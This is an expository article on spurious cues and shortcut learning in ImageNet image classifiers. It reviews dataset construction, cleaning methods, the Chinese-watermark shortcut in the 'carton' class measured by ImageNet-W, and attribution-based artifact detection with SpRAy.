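# Cleaning spurious cues out of ImageNet-scale training sets and its effect on shortcut learning

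## ImageNet, shortcut learning and the ways to clean a training set

ImageNet-1k is a collection of labeled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, which are programs that name what an image shows. It has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. A classifier learns whatever in the pixels helps predict the labels, even if it isn't part of the labeled object. If many photographs of one class carry a watermark, for example, the classifier can learn to predict that class from the watermark. Relying on such cues is called shortcut learning, and it fails when the cue is missing or appears with a different object. One remedy is to change the training set rather than the classifier. Researchers can delete the images that contain the cue, give them less weight, edit them or correct their labels. Here, cleaning means any such change made to weaken a spurious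 cue.

### From web search to labeled image

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how they built ImageNet-1k for an annual competition. They took its 1,000 classes from the WordNet database, which groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. For each class, they sent the synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a thousand images per query, so they also searched with words from the parent class added ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

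Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at the candidate images next to a definition of the class and marked those that contained the object. The organizers kept an image if a convincing majority of workers had marked it. This produced 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, each with exactly one label. The organizers collected 50,000 validation images, 50 per class, in the same way. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors.

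That check covered only whether the named object was present, not whatever else was in the picture, so images with spurious cues could pass. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the search query fixed the label before anyone looked at the image. The workers only confirmed or rejected that label. They did not know the other classes and were told to ignore clutter. Tsipras and colleagues gave 10,000 validation images to new annotators, who could choose among several plausible labels. In 2,156 of the images they found objects from more than one ImageNet class, and in 650 of those most annotators picked a main object that differed from the label.

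Classifiers nevertheless predicted the official label on these images much more often than they would have by choosing randomly among the objects. A pickelhaube, the spiked German helmet, usually appears with a military uniform that fills more of the picture. Uniforms are common in images labeled "pickelhaube", but the helmet is uncommon in images labeled "military uniform". A classifier that has learned this asymmetry can predict the official label without judging which object the picture mainly shows. Tsipras and colleagues suggest this as the likely explanation, but they did not test it by removing the uniforms from the images.

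A different bias comes from the workers seeing the pictures at all. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) rebuilt ImageNet from LAION, a set of 400 million captioned web images, selecting images by caption alone. Their version, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's classes. Its images vary more within a class, and classifiers trained on ImageNet lose 5 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on it. The images do not seem inherently harder, because CLIP, a model that matches images with text and needs no training on ImageNet's labels, scores within about 2% on the two sets. However, CLIP also helped to choose the LAIONet images, so it may have an advantage there.

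Shirali and Hardt's explanation is that people who judge the pictures tend to keep the stereotypical ones, whereas a caption carries too little information to narrow the selection that far. They found some support in ImageNetV2, a later replica of the test set, where the versions that admitted images with fewer votes from workers look more like LAIONet. None of this shows directly that classifiers use shortcuts, but stereotypical pictures of an object presumably also share settings and angles, which give a classifier more cues to use besides the object.

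### Core features, spurious cues and shortcuts

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) defines *core features* as those that always belong to the object. Limbs are a core feature of a dog. A *spurious cue* predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. An *artifact* is a spurious cue introduced when the images were made or collected, such as a watermark or a border.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly divides cues by origin. Water behind a waterbird is a cue that exists in the world, since waterbirds live there. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, the cue comes from the sampling. Removing the signature discards nothing useful, but a classifier that ignores the water may do slightly worse on ordinary photographs of birds, where the water is informative.

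Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task, not on how strongly the cue correlates with the class, though the literature is not unanimous. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a correlation can be perfect and still spurious. The objection seems right, because if every cow in the training set stood on grass, grass would perfectly predict the label and still not be part of a cow.

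Whether a cue is spurious also depends on the class. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) examined the five internal features of a trained network that were most predictive of each ImageNet class. They showed workers the images in which each feature was strongest and asked whether it belonged to the object itself (core) or to a separate object or the background (spurious). The workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs spurious, and 357 of the 1,000 classes had at least one spurious feature. The true number of affected classes is probably higher, since only five features were examined per class. One feature, apparently mountains, was spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano", so removing mountains from the whole training set would make those last two classes harder to learn. A spurious cue can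 also be useful. When the glare of a flame hides a matchstick, the flame is the best evidence that the matchstick is there.

*Shortcut learning* is learning to predict from spurious cues, so that accuracy falls where the cue is absent or misleading. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed, because it had learned location. Shape was the intended rule, but nothing in the training images indicated this, since at least three rules fit them equally well: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, as the moons were smaller.

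More data of the same sort would not help in that example, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that it rarely helps in practice, because very large datasets have systematic biases too. Which rule a network learns depends partly on which is easier to learn. According to Ye and colleagues, ordinary training will favor the cue over the object when the cue is easier to learn and the correlation is strong. The problem is also called "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was following its questioners' faces. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists several more names, which suggests that many separate literatures deal with it.

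### What cleaning changes

*Standard training* minimizes the average loss over all training images with equal weight, a procedure with the technical name of empirical risk minimization. If each image gets a weight of its own, the quantity to minimize is

$$L(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, $y_i$ its label, $f(x_i)$ the classifier's prediction and $w_i$ the weight. The loss $\ell$ grows as the prediction departs from the label. In standard training every $w_i$ is the same.

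Deletion sets $w_i$ to 0 for the removed images. Reweighting gives $w_i$ another value, typically low where the cue accompanies its usual class and high where it does not. Resampling draws some images more often than others, which on average has the same effect as reweighting. Editing changes $x_i$, for instance by painting over a watermark or moving the object to another background. *Targeted augmentation* is editing that makes a known cue appear in all classes or vary at random. Relabeling changes $y_i$ and leaves the image unchanged.

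Surveys classify these methods slightly differently. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* sorts remedies by whether they intervene in the dataset, in the model or at prediction time. Its dataset level includes selecting images, augmenting them before or during training, and splitting them by environment (for X-rays, by hospital, for example). It puts reweighting at the model level because reweighting leaves the images unchanged, whereas *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) counts both resampling and reweighting among the methods that change the data. The difference matters little in the formula, where deleting an image is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

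### An invented watermark

Some images in ImageNet's "carton" class carry a watermark. The following example is similar, but its numbers are invented. Suppose a class has 1,300 training images, of which 390 (30%) carry a certain watermark, and only 130 images in the other 999 classes carry it. That class then has 75% of the 520 watermarked images but only 0.1% of the whole training set. The table gives the effect of several changes.

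| Change to the training set | Watermarked images in the class | Watermarked images elsewhere | Chance that a watermarked image belongs to the class | Share of the class in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 390 | 130 | 75% | 0.10% |
| Delete 351 of the 390 | 39 | 130 | 23% | 0.07% |
| Delete 389 of the 390 | 1 | 130 | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Delete all 390 | 0 | 130 | 0% | 0.07% |
| Add the watermark to 30% of every class | 390 | about 384,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

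Deleting 351 images lowers the figure from 75% to 23%, but 23% is still some 300 times the class's share of the training set, and the cue is uninformative only when the last two columns agree. Even if only one watermarked image remains in the class, the watermark is about ten times as common there as expected by chance. If that image is deleted too, the watermark occurs in 130 images, none of them in this class, so it becomes evidence against the class. On paper, then, no number of these deletions makes the watermark uninformative, though it is uncertain how much so few images would affect a network.

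Adding the watermark to 30% of every class makes it uninformative without losing any photographs. However, someone has to edit about 384,000 images instead of deleting 390, and has to know exactly what the watermark looks like. This is easy with a watermark but hard with, say, a typical kind of lighting.

In theory, reweighting can also make the watermark uninformative, if each of the 390 images gets a weight of about 0.00024. At a weight of 0.1, the images together count as 39, and the watermark predicts the class 23% of the time, the same as after deleting 351 of them.

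In deep networks, however, giving an image a small weight may not have the same effect as deleting it. A deleted image has no influence however long training lasts, but the effect of a weight can fade. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights shifted the predictions early in training, but the effect disappeared after enough passes through the data. They think this happens because weights matter only when a network must sacrifice some images for others, and a large network can fit every training image. Penalizing large network parameters restored part of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a replication, came to the same conclusion.

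### How to tell whether cleaning worked

*In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on test images gathered the same way as the training images. For ImageNet that usually means the validation set, which has the same cues as the training set. In the invented example, about 15 of the 50 validation images of the class would carry the watermark, and a classifier that relies on it would get them right. Successful cleaning can therefore lower this accuracy, so a small drop does not prove that the cleaning failed. The classifier may also still use the shortcut if the score is unchanged.

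*Out-of-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on test images gathered or altered so that the training cues no longer hold. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, count ImageNetV2 as in-distribution because its makers followed ImageNet's original protocol. For out-of-distribution tests, they use ImageNet-C (added noise, blur and weather), ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and toys) and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings). They found that classifiers that relied on certain texture-like patterns could do well on test sets that preserve texture but did badly on the artistic renditions. A good out-of-distribution score is therefore evidence only that a classifier doesn't depend on the cues that the test set disrupts.

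A known cue can be tested more directly by adding or removing it while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. For example, one could paste the invented watermark onto test images from all classes and count how many predictions switch to the one class. Singla and colleagues use a broader test, in which they cover everything outside the core features with noise and measure the accuracy that remains. Models with equal ordinary accuracy differed widely on this test. However, noise also makes an image unlike any photograph, so part of a drop in accuracy may reflect poor tolerance of noise rather than reliance on the background.

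*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group of images where it does worst. A *group* is the set of images that share both a label and the presence or absence of a given cue. The measure needs no altered images, but it requires knowing which images carry the cue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most birds were placed on the background that matches their label, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model trained in the standard way reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in the worst group.

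The average hides the gap because it weights each group by its size, normally its share of the training data, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). A group with 56 of 4,795 images has a weight of 1.2%, so if its accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, the average drops by less than half a percentage point.

Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to directly minimize the loss on the worst group, and ran into much the same difficulty as Byrd and Lipton. One of their datasets was CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, with hair color as the label and gender as the cue. When the network could fit every training image, worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, no better than with standard training. A much stronger penalty on large parameters raised it to 86.7% and lowered average accuracy by about one point.

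Experiments that delete images also need a *size-matched random subset* as a control, meaning a random sample as large as the cleaned set, because a smaller training set usually makes a worse classifier whichever images are removed. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports this comparison for EfficientNet-B7, a strong network of the time, on ImageNet-A, a collection of unfamiliar images that are very hard to classify. The network got 20.6% right when trained on all of ImageNet, 10.4% when trained on a filtered 40%, and 8.5% when trained on a random 40%. Filtering therefore beat random selection by 1.9 points, but the full set still produced the most accurate classifier.

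When all the deleted images come from one class, the random sample has to match them by class as well as in size. The 351 images in the invented example are a negligible part of ImageNet but 27% of their class. Deleting 351 random images from the whole training set would most likely miss that class, so the fair comparison deletes 351 random images from the class itself.

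## The watermark in the carton class

Many of ImageNet's training images labeled "carton", the class for cardboard boxes, have a watermark of Chinese text across the center. Anders, Weber and colleagues noticed it in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) when they clustered heatmaps of a network's predictions. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a test set to measure how much classifiers depend on such text, and tried a training method to remove that dependence.

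### Where the text comes from

Li and colleagues write only that "many" carton training images have the watermark. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) gives the closest thing to a count, reporting that 42 of 100 randomly drawn carton training images have it. At that rate, a class of ImageNet's usual size would have about 300 to 550 watermarked images. Because the sample was only 100 images, the true share could be from about a third to a half.

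None of the 50 carton images in the validation set has the watermark. If they came from the same pool as the training images, about 21 would be expected to have it, and chance cannot plausibly explain a count of zero. The images in the two sets must have been found or selected differently, though it is unclear how. A classifier therefore gains nothing from the watermark on the validation set, unlike in the invented example, and the ordinary validation images already test whether it recognizes a carton without the watermark.

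The watermarks contain the names of carton factories or of people to contact there. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that the correlation already existed on the web, where factories put their names on pictures of their boxes, and that these pictures ended up in the training set. This is plausible because ImageNet's organizers also searched in Chinese, and their workers checked only that each image showed the object. Some carton images also have a domain name or a timestamp in the bottom right corner, but networks probably learn little from these because the usual preprocessing crops images to the center.

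### ImageNet-W

Heatmaps of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, highlight the watermark when the network predicts "carton". But the box is usually in the center of the picture too, so heatmaps make it hard to tell which of the two the network is using. Li and colleagues therefore added a watermark to all 50,000 validation images and called the result ImageNet-W. Their watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times in a line of half-transparent white characters across the center. It resembles the factory watermarks but doesn't copy any of them.

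They measure reliance on the watermark in two ways:

$$\text{IN-W Gap} = \text{accuracy on ImageNet-W} - \text{accuracy on the validation set}$$

$$\text{Carton Gap} = \text{carton accuracy on ImageNet-W} - \text{carton accuracy on the validation set}$$

Both gaps are zero for a network that ignores the watermark. A negative IN-W Gap means the network makes more mistakes when the watermark is present. A positive Carton Gap means the network recognizes more of the same cartons with the watermark than without it. The Carton Gap is a coarse measure because each of the 50 carton images counts for 2 percentage points.

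ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. For example, it had recognized one goldfish before but now classified it as a carton. Its accuracy on carton images rose from 48% to 88%, or 20 more correct out of 50. Li and colleagues attribute the low starting accuracy to the missing watermark. That is plausible, but cartons also look a lot like crates and packets, so a network without any shortcut might find the class difficult.

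The table gives a selection of their results. The last column is the change in the probability of "carton", averaged over all 50,000 images.

| Network | Training images | Ordinary accuracy | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Change in carton probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 76.1% | -26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer | ImageNet-1k | 79.6% | -6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
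| ViT-H/14, first trained to fill in hidden parts of images | ImageNet-1k | 86.9% | -3.5 | +30 | +0.43 |
| ViT-H/14, first trained on Instagram images | 3.6 billion images, then ImageNet-1k | 88.5% | -3.1 | +18 | +0.35 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's web images | 76.5% | -4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million images | 72.7% | -4.9 | +12 | +0.03 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion images | 77.9% | -3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |

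The average drop across the nineteen networks in the main comparison was 10.7 points. That average depends on the choice of networks, and seven were versions of ResNet-50, which lost between 15 and 27 points. Larger networks and those with more training data lost less, but none had a gap of zero. The two gaps also don't shrink together. The large vision transformer lost only 6.2 points overall, yet it still recognized 17 more cartons with the watermark.

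CLIP recognized six to eight more of the 50 carton images with the watermark than without it, although it needs no training on ImageNet's labels and so cannot have learned the cue by training on ImageNet's labeled cartons. Li and colleagues found a likely source in LAION, the training set of some versions of CLIP, where pictures of cartons have similar watermarks. They show no such pictures from OpenAI's own training set, and the evidence is weaker for the version trained on that set. It also recognized six more cartons with the watermark, but the probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 1.75 points on average, compared with 13.76 points for the LAION-trained version of the same size.

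The last column of the table also suggests that the IN-W Gap measures more than the carton shortcut. OpenAI's CLIP lost 4.4 points of accuracy while its average probability of "carton" barely moved, so most of its new mistakes must have another cause, perhaps that the text covers part of the object. In ResNet-50, the probability of "carton" rose about a hundredfold, from 0.07% to 7.6%, so the shortcut matters there, but it may not account for the whole 26.7-point drop.

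Li and colleagues also put other texts on the images and tested ResNet-50 again.

| Text on the image | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" three times in Chinese (ImageNet-W) | -26.64 | +40 |
| The numbers one to six in Chinese | -6.12 | +22 |
| "Shortcut" in Japanese | -2.66 | +18 |
| "Shortcut" twice in Korean | -12.30 | +34 |
| "Shortcut" in English | -6.39 | +8 |
| The first twelve letters of the alphabet | -5.54 | +4 |
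| "Shortcut" in Arabic | -7.79 | +4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters, rather than its content. Every text lowered accuracy, but the size of the drop varied tenfold. Latin letters lowered accuracy by 5.5 points and gained only two cartons, so most of that loss probably has little to do with cartons. Chinese numerals, which have few strokes, lowered accuracy by about the same amount but gained eleven cartons. Li and colleagues think intricate characters have more effect because they look more like the factory watermarks. They chose the text for ImageNet-W partly because it produced the largest gaps, so the benchmark is closer to a worst case than to a typical watermark.

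The result does not depend on the particular photographs. On ImageNetV2, the same watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.1 points.

All of these networks date from 2022 or earlier, and newer scores are hard to compare with theirs. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses ImageNet-W to study how well one can remove a concept from a network's internal representation of an image. It adapts ImageNet-W to ten classes, with class names as the watermark text, and tests the established models CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. Its results therefore give little indication of how current models would do on the two original gaps.

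### Putting watermarks on every class

As a remedy, Li and colleagues tried a targeted augmentation. They overlaid random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters on training images from all classes, varying the number, size and position of the characters, and trained on these images together with the originals. The network therefore had no fixed text to memorize, and what it learned had to carry over to the different text in ImageNet-W.

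They took a trained ResNet-50 and retrained only its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into scores for the 1,000 classes. This takes much less computation than training from scratch, and it can work if the features already describe the box well enough and the only problem is that the last layer gives too much weight to those that respond to text.

| ResNet-50 | Ordinary accuracy | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap |
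|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.13% | -26.64 | +40 |
| Last layer retrained on the original images | 76.39% | -25.40 | +30 |
| Last layer retrained with random watermarks added | 76.32% | -5.78 | +14 |

The second row is the right baseline for the third. Retraining the last layer changes the network slightly even if the images stay the same, and here that alone lowered the Carton Gap from +40 to +30, or from 20 cartons to 15. Comparing the remedy with the released network would attribute those five cartons to the watermarks as well, when the watermarks account only for the fall from 15 cartons to 7.

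Eight cartons are not many, particularly when retraining without any watermarks can shift the figure by five. The IN-W Gap is stronger evidence because it uses all 50,000 images. It shrank by almost 20 points, so the network got about 9,800 more of the watermarked images right relative to its ordinary accuracy. The remaining 5.78 points are close to the drop that Latin letters caused in the released network, so some of that loss may come from the text hiding parts of the picture, which cleaning would not fix.

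Ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.07 points, or 35 images in 50,000. As one would expect, the remedy did not help with other kinds of unfamiliar images. The drop in accuracy on the paintings, cartoons and toys of ImageNet-R was 56.22 points both with and without the added watermarks. Reliance on backgrounds rose slightly, and the corresponding gap grew from 5.19 to 5.34 points. Remedies aimed at texture or background mostly left the watermark shortcut in place or strengthened it.

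The Carton Gap may not have reached zero partly because the training mix included the original images. Suppose 42% of the original cartons have a watermark, almost no other originals do, and the network sees each original once, plus one copy with a random watermark. Then 71% of the carton images in the mix have a watermark, compared with about 50% in the other classes. Watermarks would still be 1.4 times as common on cartons as elsewhere, which is far less than before but still a weak cue. The actual proportions may have been different.

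*Disentangled Explanations* tests much the same idea on a smaller scale with VGG16, an older network. The test uses "carton" and the four classes that VGG16 most often confuses with it: "crate", "envelope", "packet" and "safe". Adding Chinese watermarks to a quarter of the non-carton images lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Retraining the last layer on images with such watermarks recovered 4.8 points. Estimating the watermark's contribution to the carton score and subtracting it recovered 3.6 points without retraining. This test is easier than ImageNet-W in one respect, because the watermarks for training and testing apparently came from the same three carton images.

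### Deleting or repairing the carton images

None of these experiments included the most obvious step, which is to train a new network from scratch after deleting the watermarked cartons or painting over the text. It is therefore an open question how much of the shortcut would remain if the network had never seen the factory watermarks.

Anders and colleagues call deletion the most naive approach. It discards whatever else the network could have learned from the images, which hurts most when a class has few images, and retraining can take a lot of computation. The loss of data would be serious for "carton", because deletion would remove about two fifths of the class. A fair test would also need a size-matched control, a second network trained after deleting the same number of carton images without watermarks.

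Painting over the text would keep the boxes, but Anders and colleagues point out that a watermark is easier to add than to remove, because an opaque one destroys the pixels beneath it. This is a reason to prefer augmentation, although some of the carton watermarks are transparent, so those images might be repaired well.

The watermark also appears in other classes, so deleting it from the carton class alone would leave it as evidence for those classes.

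### Other classes that respond to Chinese text

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, looked for such classes. They took 998 ordinary ImageNet images, having dropped two others that already had Chinese watermarks, and made four sets of copies with seven random characters at a random position. One set used Chinese characters, one Latin, one Hindi and one digits. They then ran all the images through 20 well-known networks and compared each class's scores with and without the text.

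Their measure is the area under the ROC curve, abbreviated AUC. In this case it is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a watermark gets a higher score for the class than a randomly chosen image without one. A value of 0.5 means that the text makes no difference to the ranking, 1 means that it always raises the score, and 0 means that it always lowers it. Since either extreme reveals that a network detects the text, they define its sensitivity as

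$$d = \max(\text{AUC},\, 1 - \text{AUC})$$

Chinese characters had a much stronger effect than the other three kinds of text. They raised the scores of "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", among other classes. Latin letters and digits mainly raised the scores of classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is part of the object. Bykov and colleagues infer that the response to Chinese text is a shortcut, because a broom or an apron has no natural connection with writing. The inference is weaker for monitors, which often have text on the screen. The scores of some classes fell when Chinese characters appeared.

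Nearly all the networks had classes that were sensitive to Chinese text, and GoogLeNet had the most, with 285 out of 1,000. Bykov and colleagues measured the networks' scores and did not count watermarks class by class, so we can't conclude that all 285 classes have watermarks in their training images. A score can also rise consistently without changing a prediction. Still, the figure suggests that cleaning only the carton class would miss part of the problem. Other marks may cause similar trouble. *SLANT* (2024) describes a semi-automatic tool that searches for spurious logos, including company brands, event advertisements and graphic signs.

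The shortcut can also spread to networks for other tasks. Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet, freeze it and train only a new last layer on their own images. The new classifier then inherits features that detect Chinese text. Retraining the ImageNet network's last layer, as Li and colleagues did, does not help here, because developers replace that layer and keep the frozen features.

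Bykov and colleagues ranked the roughly 2,200 final features of DenseNet-161 by their sensitivity to Chinese text, then left out the most sensitive ones when they trained a new last layer for Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 object classes. Dropping 0.5% of the features (about 11) made the new classes much less sensitive to the text, and dropping up to 10% caused no significant loss of accuracy. The method changes the network rather than the data, so it isn't cleaning in the sense used here, but it is useful to someone who has the network and cannot retrain it. The main outcome was again the ranking of scores, so the experiment did not measure how many predictions on watermarked Caltech images would have been wrong before and after the features were dropped.

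### Learning to erase shortcuts

All of these remedies require someone to know about the watermark first. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, tried to do without that knowledge. They put a second network, which they call a lens, in front of the classifier and let it edit the images during training. The lens has two parts. One produces a mask $A$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, that marks where to change the image. The other produces replacement content $R$. From the original image $I$ the lens makes

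$$I' = A \cdot R + (1 - A) \cdot I$$

Where $A$ is 0 the image stays as it is, and where $A$ is 1 the replacement takes over completely.

The two networks train against each other. The classifier learns to predict the label, while the lens learns to make the classifier fail by removing whatever it relies on. Without limits, the lens could simply erase the object. Müller and colleagues therefore keep the mask-making part small, so that it can find only simple patterns, and add a penalty for changing too much of the image:

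$$L_{\text{repr}} = \max(\rho, \bar{A}) - \rho$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the average of the mask over all pixels, roughly the fraction of the image that the lens has changed, and $\rho$ is the fraction it may change without penalty. Beyond $\rho$, the penalty grows with $\bar{A}$. In early trials, the classifier stopped using a shortcut once the lens had removed it. The lens then stopped removing the shortcut, and the classifier went back to using it. To dampen this cycle, the classifier also received an unedited copy of each image.

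The ImageNet experiment is small and uses planted shortcuts instead of the real carton watermark. It uses grayscale images of two similar classes, "goose" and "pelican", with a logo or a text watermark added as the shortcut. The test images are clean, and each run was repeated three times. The table gives average accuracy with 95% confidence intervals; guessing would score about 50%.

| Shortcut in the training images | Without the lens | With the lens |
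|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% ± 1.1 | 76.1% ± 2.8 |
| Logo | 51.9% ± 2.0 | 74.1% ± 9.0 |
| Watermark | 52.4% ± 1.4 | 61.0% ± 5.2 |

Both shortcuts reduced the ordinary classifier to little better than guessing. The lens restored most of the lost accuracy with the logo, though the wide interval means the runs differed a lot. With the watermark, the case most like the carton class, it restored only about a third. The watermark stretched across the whole image, and the method works best on small, compact cues. The method also relies somewhat on prior knowledge. In a separate experiment with colored dots on small photographs, the best value of $\rho$ was about the share of the image that the dot covered, and much larger values harmed the classifier. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut's size would have to find a good value by trial and error.

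Müller and colleagues report that the lens has no drawbacks when the data contain no shortcut. Accuracy rose slightly on the small photographs, from 75.1% to 76.7%, but fell by 2.8 points on the geese and pelicans. The confidence intervals overlap, so three runs are too few to tell whether the loss is real. If it is, a likely cause is the assumption that shortcuts are small and real features are large. A pelican's bill is small in the picture, yet it is one of the best ways to tell a pelican from a goose.

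## Finding artifacts with explanation maps and neutralizing them

Anders and colleagues found the carton watermark with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the training images of a class by what a trained network uses in them. Images that share an artifact tend to end up in the same group. The researchers also proposed two ways to neutralize a known artifact, either by changing the training data or by changing the network.

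### From heatmaps to a ranking of classes

An attribution map is a heatmap of how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. It can expose a shortcut in a single image, but nobody can read over a million maps. An earlier version of SpRAy clustered the maps, but a person still had to judge the number of clusters for each class. Anders and colleagues automated more of this process to apply it to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the network VGG-16.

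They first compute an attribution map for each training image of a class, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the network's score for the class and works backward through the layers. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. This keeps the total the same, so the values assigned to the pixels add up to the original score.

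SpRAy then links each map to the few maps most similar to it, which gives a graph with images as nodes. If $A$ is the matrix of similarities and $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the normalized Laplacian of the graph is

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each image a short list of coordinates, called its spectral embedding. Images whose maps are strongly linked to each other get similar coordinates, so ordinary clustering algorithms can easily group them.

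To decide which classes deserve a closer look, Anders and colleagues calculate a separability score:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

Here $\mathbb{K}$ is a set of clusterings of the same class, for example with different numbers of clusters. $R(C)$ measures how far apart the clusters in $C$ are compared with the spread inside them. A high $\tau$ means the network treats some images of the class very differently from the rest.

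That could have an innocent explanation, so in the last step a person looks at the outlying clusters. "Laptop" had a strikingly high score because of a large cluster of near-copies that all showed the same computer-rendered laptop lid from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns printed on the lid. Other clusters revealed a watermark in the corner of "garbage truck" images, a gray border around "mountain bike" images, and mannequins wearing the shawls in "stole" images.

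The "swimming trunks" class shows why this step is hard to automate. Anders and colleagues removed one cluster at a time to see which contributed most to the separability. The top two clusters contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. Only the third of the 32 clusters showed an artifact-like pattern, men's bare upper bodies. This class separated best when they took the attribution maps from an intermediate layer of the network instead of the pixels. Laptop lids and borders, which look much the same in every picture, separated best at the pixels.

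### What the ranking misses

To check $\tau$, Anders and colleagues inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and noted which seemed to have an artifact. They calculated the AUC within each set, the probability that a class with an artifact has a higher $\tau$ than a class without one. The AUC was high among the top 20 and close to chance in the other two sets.

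They conclude that a high $\tau$ is an excellent indicator of an artifact but a low $\tau$ does not rule one out, since some of the lowest-scoring classes had artifacts. The first claim seems too strong. The 63 random classes could have any value of $\tau$, yet ranking them by $\tau$ was almost no help in identifying which had artifacts. The score therefore seems useful mainly for finding a few extreme classes. The check also depends on the researchers' judgment of what counts as an artifact.

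A test with planted artifacts shows that SpRAy can also miss a shortcut that a network has learned. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for each network they colored 20% of the training images of one digit. When they colored all the test images, the network trained with colored 8s often mistook other digits for an 8, but its $\tau$ was close to zero. The network trained with colored 1s rarely mistook other digits for a 1, even though its $\tau$ was high.

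*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* measures how well SpRAy separates images with the real carton watermark from the others. The best of SpRAy's four clusters reached an AUC of 0.842. A newer method that splits each heatmap into parts, one for each set of directions in the network's features, reached 0.909. Either method would be a good start for listing watermarked cartons, but the list would still need checking by hand.

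People also make mistakes when they read heatmaps. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, trained one network to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it. They showed people explanations of the networks' predictions and asked whether the border had mattered. People who saw Integrated Gradients, a common type of heatmap, correctly identified 53.7% of the cases where it had mattered and 49.7% of those where it had not. This is about as good as guessing, yet they were the most confident of all the participants. The researchers' own method, which adds example images of what each part of the network responds to, raised the figures to 89.1% and 72.6%. SpRAy's users have an advantage over the study's participants because they see a whole cluster of similar images at once.

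### Why outlier detection fails

Looking for images with unusual internal features would be simpler than using heatmaps, and it works well against backdoors. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a small pattern to training images from many classes and changes all their labels to one target class. A network trained on these images predicts the target class whenever the pattern appears.

A known defense, Spectral Signatures, gives each image $i$ with a certain label an outlier score:

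$$s_i = \big((a_i - \bar{a}) \cdot u\big)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the network's internal features for image $i$, $\bar{a}$ is their average over the class, and $u$ is the direction in which the features vary most. Images with high scores are suspected of containing an artifact.

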